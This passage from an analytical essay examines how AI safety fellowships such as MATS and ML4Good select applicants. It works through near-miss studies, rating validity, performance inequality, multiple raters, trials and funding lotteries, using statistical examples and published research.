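Thomas-Walters pointed out that neither of his objections applies to her own proposal. A study of past cohorts takes no places from anyone, and people who applied in 2023 or 2024 have already had time to find jobs and publish. MATS had no common score for those applicants, but if it kept each mentor's ranking, it could instead compare the lowest-ranked applicants who got an offer from each mentor with the highest-ranked who didn't, much as Bol and colleagues did.

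The commenter who suggested random admission also pointed out that a program could run a retrospective analysis privately and publish it only if the results were flattering. Another person recommended publishing the methods and the outcomes to be measured before anyone saw the data, and having the applicants' careers judged by someone who didn't know who got in. Keeping that information from the judge would take some care, because many LinkedIn profiles list the fellowship.

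Thomas-Walters acknowledged that most programs are too small to do this alone. Suppose 60% of people who were narrowly selected and 40% of those narrowly rejected end up in the field. A study would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For a 10-point difference, it would need about 390 in each group. It would need about four times as many people if it also had to estimate how success rises with the score near the cutoff.

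A program with 30 places might have five or ten real near misses per round, so it could take a decade or more to detect even the larger difference. MATS could detect it in a few cohorts if each of about 25 research streams supplied one or two people on each side of the cutoff. Thomas-Walters suggested pooling data from several programs. This would be faster, but it would average the effects of an eight-day bootcamp and a three-month fellowship unless there were enough people to analyze each separately.

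Some programs also have no suitable cutoff. BlueDot's 2022 course is a hard case because the minority of applicants it rejected may have been clearly unsuitable. The person who had rated applicants for ML4Good said a program may admit everyone who meets a fixed standard and run a smaller cohort if few do. That standard can still work as a cutoff if raters don't adjust scores to push favorites over it.

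The same person's main doubt was about the few best participants, who have no counterparts just below the cutoff. Another commenter imagined a cohort of 60 in which one person accounts for half the impact. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make more difference to those near the cutoff.

She is probably right that outstanding applicants are more likely to get a job anyway. But helping a future founder start six months earlier could be worth more than bringing several average researchers into the field. MATS alumni have credited the program with such changes, including the creation of Apollo Research. A near-miss study can't test those claims, because the people involved were not necessarily near misses.

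### Reading the result

A large enough study would show how much a place helps someone who barely gets in, which would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places. It would compare the program with whatever applicants who narrowly missed out did instead, which may include joining another fellowship or getting in on a second application. If most of those who narrowly missed out on MATS went to similar programs, the study could find little difference even if fellowships in general help a great deal.

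A study that compares applicants a program narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected could also overestimate what the program does for the field. Suppose 100 people from each group compete for 100 jobs. Without the program, each group would get 50. With it, the accepted group gets 60 and the rejected group gets 40, so the study finds a difference of 20 percentage points even though the number of people working in AI safety hasn't changed. Thomas-Walters noted that a placement adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. She suggested asking hiring managers who else they had considered.

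A near-miss study would not show whether the ratings ranked the whole pool correctly. The jump at the cutoff could be 20 points whether the ratings were excellent or random. To test the ratings, a program would have to follow people further from the cutoff. Rejected applicants are especially useful because none of them got a place, so if the higher-rated ones still do better, admission to that program can't be the reason.

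MATS could randomly select 300 of the roughly 2,000 applicants it rejected for summer 2026, drawing from across the range of scores, and look up their careers in late 2027. That sample would be large enough to measure a correlation to within about 0.11. MATS would also need to record who had since joined another fellowship, because other programs may favor the same applicants and give them the advantages that MATS did not.

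## How many of the people who matter most can a program expect to pick?

Even if a program's early ratings had a validity of 0.3 for influence ten years later, a funder using them to find a handful of exceptional people would miss most of them. A validity of 0.3 would be impressive, since even work samples average only 0.33 for job performance.

If 20 of 1,000 trainees will turn out to matter most, and a program backs the 100 it rates highest, it can expect the following results under the normal model.

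| Validity of the ratings | Of the 20, backed | Of the 20, missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (chance) | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 17.0 |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| 0.5 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| 0.7 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

A validity of 0.3 nearly triples the number found, which is a valuable gain, but the program still misses 14 of the 20. Even with a validity of 0.5, which is higher than the average for any single predictor in the revised table of hiring methods, the program misses more than half.

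### Where the numbers come from

If ratings and influence are both scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the 20 most influential people, who are the top 2%, average 2.42 above the mean for influence. At a validity of 0.3, their ratings average only 0.3 × 2.42, or 0.73, above the mean, while a trainee needs about 1.28 to be in the top 100 by rating. Ratings vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or 0.95, so about 28% of the 20, or 5.6 people, score high enough.

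With the same ratings, the program would have to back about 240 trainees to find 10 of the 20, and about 530 to find 16.

Employers have used this reasoning since 1939, when Taylor and Russell published tables for it. The tables show what share of hires will succeed, given the base rate of success, the share of applicants hired and the validity of the test. *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to software that does the calculation, has an example in which half of all applicants would succeed and the employer hires the top 20% on a test with a validity of 0.35. About 70% of those hired succeed.

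At a validity of 0.3, about 71 of the 100 trainees the program backs will turn out better than the median trainee. This is much higher than 5.6 out of 100, mostly because the base rate is higher: half of all trainees are above the median. The same ratings can therefore be good enough for an employer who wants competent staff but disappoint a funder who wants future leaders.

The guide warns users to treat the normal model as an assumption. Skewed influence wouldn't change these numbers, just as it wouldn't change the odds for pairs of trainees. A bigger worry is that ratings may predict less well at the top. If raters can easily spot people who can't do the work but have little idea which of the good ones will be exceptional, the program would find fewer than 5.6. The example also leaves out any help trainees get from being backed.

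The numbers are also averages, so a program that looked back at one group of 1,000 could easily reach the wrong conclusion about its own judgment. It would pick four or more of the 20 about one time in eight using worthless ratings, and three or fewer about one time in seven using ratings with a validity of 0.3.

### Do a few people really do most of the work?

Kairos and others in AI safety assume that a few people account for much of the field's impact. The best-known evidence for such inequality in other fields comes from a 2012 paper. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) examined 198 samples totaling 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. A power law, a curve with a long tail of extreme values, fit 186 of the samples better than a bell curve did.

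O'Boyle and Aguinis's largest dataset covers 490,185 researchers who published in the top five journals of 54 fields between 2000 and mid-2009. The top 1% produced 10% of the output, and the top 5% produced 26%. About two thirds of the researchers produced less than the mean. They argue that employers should stop trying to measure small differences among ordinary workers and concentrate on identifying the few at the top.

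In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied that much of the skew comes from the way people measure performance. They list seven conditions a measure should meet, such as combining several behaviors, covering a fixed period, comparing people in similar jobs and including the full range of performers. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, athletics and simulations, they found that the more closely a measure met these conditions, the better its scores fit a bell curve. They conclude that large departures from a bell curve are "in many cases an artifact of measurement".

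The data on researchers are open to this criticism. They leave out everyone who published nothing in those journals, and a doctoral student who wrote one paper in 2008 counts the same as a laboratory head active for the whole period. The comparison with a bell curve was also a weak test, since nobody in the data could have fewer than one paper.

Aguinis later revised the claim about power laws. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) compared seven kinds of curve on 229 samples. They concluded that curves with an exponential tail, which falls off faster than a power law, best described 75% of the samples. The top 10% produce about a third of the total on a simple exponential curve, compared with 99.5% in the paper's illustration of a pure power law.

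Joo and colleagues also think that exponential tails arise when some people keep adding output faster than others. They infer that someone's rate of output, rather than the amount they start with, should predict their later output. A mentor who accepted this would pay more attention to how quickly a fellow gets things done than to their résumé. However, the researchers inferred this from the shapes of distribution curves and did not track beginners.

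The argument about measurement matters less to a funder than to a psychologist, because influence still counts if someone gained it by happening to choose the right topic or join the right laboratory. But raters can't foresee that kind of luck, so the more of the skew it explains, the lower the validity they can expect from their predictions.

### What a miss costs

Counting how many of the 20 a program finds treats them all as equally valuable. To allow for differences, suppose that the logarithm of each trainee's contribution follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, where a larger σ means more inequality. If the program backs the top 10% and its ratings have a validity of r, the share of all contributions that comes from the people it backs is:

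share = Φ(r × σ − 1.28)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A σ of 1 roughly reproduces the figures for researchers' papers.

| Inequality | Share from the top 1% of trainees | From 100 backed at random | At a validity of 0.3 | With perfect ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (σ = 0.25) | 2% | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Like researchers' papers (σ = 1) | 9% | 10% | 16% | 39% |
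| Extreme (σ = 2) | 37% | 10% | 25% | 76% |

When people contribute about equally, it hardly matters whom the program backs. As contributions become more unequal, the ratings become more useful, but the gap between them and perfect ratings also widens, from 4 percentage points to 51. In the most unequal case, much depends on the most important trainee, and ratings with a validity of 0.3 would put that person in the top 100 only a little over a third of the time.

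The ML4Good rater's impression, which they called rough and circumstantial, was that a bootcamp's best three participants often outdo all the others combined. That can happen without extreme inequality. On the curve for researchers' papers, the top fifth (three people in a group of 15) produce about 56% of the total. ML4Good runs larger bootcamps partly because its staff can't be sure in advance who the best three will be.

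The same rater recalls no one who rose from the bottom tenth to the top tenth, which is also compatible with mediocre ratings. At a validity of 0.3, each person in the bottom tenth has about a 3% chance of reaching the top tenth, so there is roughly an even chance that no one would do so in twelve bootcamps. The rater also can't recall the outcomes of applicants ML4Good rejected, or of anyone who became influential after the rater lost touch with them.

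### What could a program do differently?

Some ways of using weak ratings work better than others. The table compares several policies on the same 1,000 trainees, starting from one rater whose scores have a validity of 0.3.

| Policy | Of the 20, backed |
|---|---|
| Back the 100 rated highest | 5.6 |
| Average four raters' scores and back the top 100 | 7.4 |
| Give the top 300 a short trial and back the best 100 | About 9 |
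| Back the top 80 and draw 20 more from the next 40 | 5.6 |
| Draw 100 at random from the top 200 | 4.5 |
| Drop the lowest 200 and draw 100 from the rest | 2.4 |

The better policies mainly take up experienced researchers' time. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors per cohort, so it can't add mentors as easily as it adds applicants.

**A minimum bar.** Dropping the lowest-rated 200 loses one of the 20 on average, where chance would lose four. Dropping the whole lower half loses four or five. Junior staff or a language model can apply a low bar before any mentor reads a file. But dropping 200 still leaves 800 people for 100 places, so the program needs some way to choose among them.

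Programs should also be careful about adding more cutoffs. In one example in *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, applicants must score in the top half on each of two tests, which have validities of 0.40 and 0.35 and a correlation of 0.30. Only 30% pass both, and 58% of the people who would have succeeded fail at least one. Making an exception for people with one outstanding strength would reduce these losses, and some of them seem worth keeping, judging by the low scorers who reached MATS's streams by other routes.

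### More raters

If several people rate an applicant independently, some of their errors cancel out. Psychologists use the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate how much the average of k raters improves on one:

reliability of the average = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

If the reliability of a single rater (R) is 0.4, four raters together have a reliability of 1.6 / 2.2, or 0.73. Validity rises with the square root of reliability, so a validity of 0.30 becomes 0.30 × √(0.73 / 0.40), or about 0.40.

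| Raters | Reliability | Validity | Of the 20, backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 7.4 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 8.1 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.47 | 8.8 |

Adding a second rater helps more than adding any later one. Even with unlimited raters, the program would miss 11 of the 20, because a perfectly consistent rating would still reflect only the application.

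Reviewers of research grants seem to follow the formula fairly well. *A year in metascience (2025)* (UK Metascience Unit, 2025) reports that agreement rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. If three reviewers together have a reliability of 0.4, the formula gives about 0.18 for one reviewer and 0.67 for nine. So one grant reviewer may be much less reliable than the rater in the example, though more reliable than the researchers in *TASTE*.

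The formula assumes that raters make independent errors and are trying to measure the same thing. If all four raters are impressed by the same famous referee, averaging their scores will not remove the bias. Raters may also look for different things. In the discussion of Laura Thomas-Walters's audit, someone with technical hiring experience described a failed round in which the panelists had different ideas of a strong candidate, but the final scores hid this. Before the next round, the panelists wrote down their criteria and agreed how much each one mattered. This takes an afternoon and probably helps more than adding a fifth rater.

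At 15 minutes per application, having three more raters read all 1,000 applications would take 750 hours. Having them read only the first rater's top 300 would take 225 hours, and those 300 would still include about 85 of the 100 people whom four raters would have chosen from the full pool.

The UK trial got so many reviewers by having applicants review one another, which also made the process 53% to 65% faster than usual. Coe reports in *Metascience comes of age* that about two thirds of the applicants surveyed strongly doubted they would get appropriate reviewers this way. Fellowship applicants would be even less experienced than those in the trial, and they would be competing with the people they rated. But their reviews would take no mentor time, so a program could compare applicants' scores with mentors' scores in one round before relying on the applicants' scores.

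### Trials and second chances

The trial policy in the table assumes that a short trial has a validity of 0.5 and that its errors are unrelated to those of the first rating. About 12 of the 20 would reach the trial, and about nine would be among the 100 people the program then backed. If the program gave all 1,000 people the trial, it would find only slightly more. This is the main argument for a staged process like Neel Nanda's.

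If each trial took two hours of mentor time, 300 trials would take 600 hours, or six hours for each of 100 mentors. The trials would take less time than adding three raters for everyone, and at a validity of 0.5 they would find more of the 20. But 0.5 is a high estimate for a trial that a mentor can judge in two hours. At 0.35, the program would find about seven of the 20, no more than with four raters.

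Letting people reapply is another way to observe them more than once, and the program doesn't have to decide in advance whom to look at again. If each of the 20 had an independent 28% chance of selection in every round, an average of 5.6 would get in on the first attempt and another four on the second. In reality the second number would be lower, because some causes of rejection, such as a degree from an unknown university, would still be there a year later. But some applicants will have improved, and the program can see how much from their later applications.

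Applicants bear much of the burden. One fellowship that expects to accept about 3.5% of applicants estimates that applying takes most people two to four hours. An applicant who had found the acceptance rate discouraging replied that most fellowships give no feedback and that repeated rejections are demoralizing. A program could at least tell the applicants who came close, and let them reuse their old answers. This would take almost no mentor time, and it might keep some of them from leaving the field, as some scientists seem to do after narrowly missing a grant.

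### Drawing lots

Some research funders already choose partly at random. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) traces the practice to the Health Research Council of New Zealand, which began using it in 2013. Most of these funders set a quality threshold and draw lots among all the proposals above it. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a narrower lottery. It estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal, funds those whose whole range is above the funding line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the rest.

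The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes an Austrian Science Fund program that removes applicants' names, screens proposals for plausibility, and has an international jury pick the fundable ones before the lottery.

A program can't expect to find more of the best people by using a lottery. Goldberg and colleagues prove that if a funder knows how review scores relate to quality, some fixed rule for choosing does at least as well on average as any lottery. They favor lotteries for funders who can't put probabilities on their uncertainty and want to limit the damage in the worst case.

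But a small lottery near the cutoff barely reduces the number of important people a program can expect to pick. In the example, the trainees ranked 81st to 100th include an average of 0.83 of the 20 important people, and those ranked 101st to 120th include 0.78. Drawing 20 names at random from these 40 trainees lowers the expected number picked by about 0.03. Drawing all 100 places from the top 200 lowers it by more than one.

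This also answers an objection from Coe, who asks why a funder that ignores a difference of 0.2 marks shouldn't ignore a difference of ten. The loss grows as the lottery covers a wider range of marks, so a funder can set the range by deciding how much it is willing to lose.

Funders who use lotteries mostly hope to save time, because reviewers can stop arguing about proposals that are almost equally good. A German-led experiment held the lottery before the review. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) estimates that this cut the economic cost by 68% compared with ordinary peer review, and about half of applicants preferred the lottery-first process.

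An early lottery is less attractive for a fellowship looking for a few exceptional people. If the program discarded 500 of the 1,000 trainees at random and backed the 100 it rated highest among the rest, it would expect to find 4.5 of the 20. Using the time saved to have a second rater read the remaining 500 would raise this to about 5.1, still below the 5.6 from reading everyone once.

Lotteries can also attract more applications. The British Academy began drawing lots for its small research grants in 2022. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications per round rose from about 600 to more than 1,100, and around 60% passed the quality threshold. The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, in line with their share of applications.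 The Academy extended the trial to 2028, partly because it was too early to judge the funded research. More applicants from overlooked groups would be welcome in AI safety, but reading their applications would take time.

There is little evidence on how well partial lotteries work. The Volkswagen Foundation introduced one for its "Experiment!" grants in 2017, and an evaluation for the foundation was favorable, particularly for unconventional research. The UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials and concluded that the evidence was too weak to call partial lotteries highly effective.

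A lottery also creates a new cutoff. In the trainee example, the person ranked 120th has a 50% chance of selection and the person ranked 121st has none. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found that, in data from a science funder and two AI conferences, changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They propose raising the chance steadily with the score instead. With four candidates and two places, for instance, the chances might be 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%.

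A lottery among people a mentor would be happy to accept would avoid most of Ryan Kidd's objection to random admission, and it might save each mentor an hour of indecision. The greater benefit may be a fair comparison between people who got a place and people who didn't. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used New Zealand's research funding lottery to compare the output of 88 researchers this way in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. A fellowship that admitted 20 of 40 people by lottery each round would need about five rounds to detect a 20-percentage-point difference in the share who later worked in the field.
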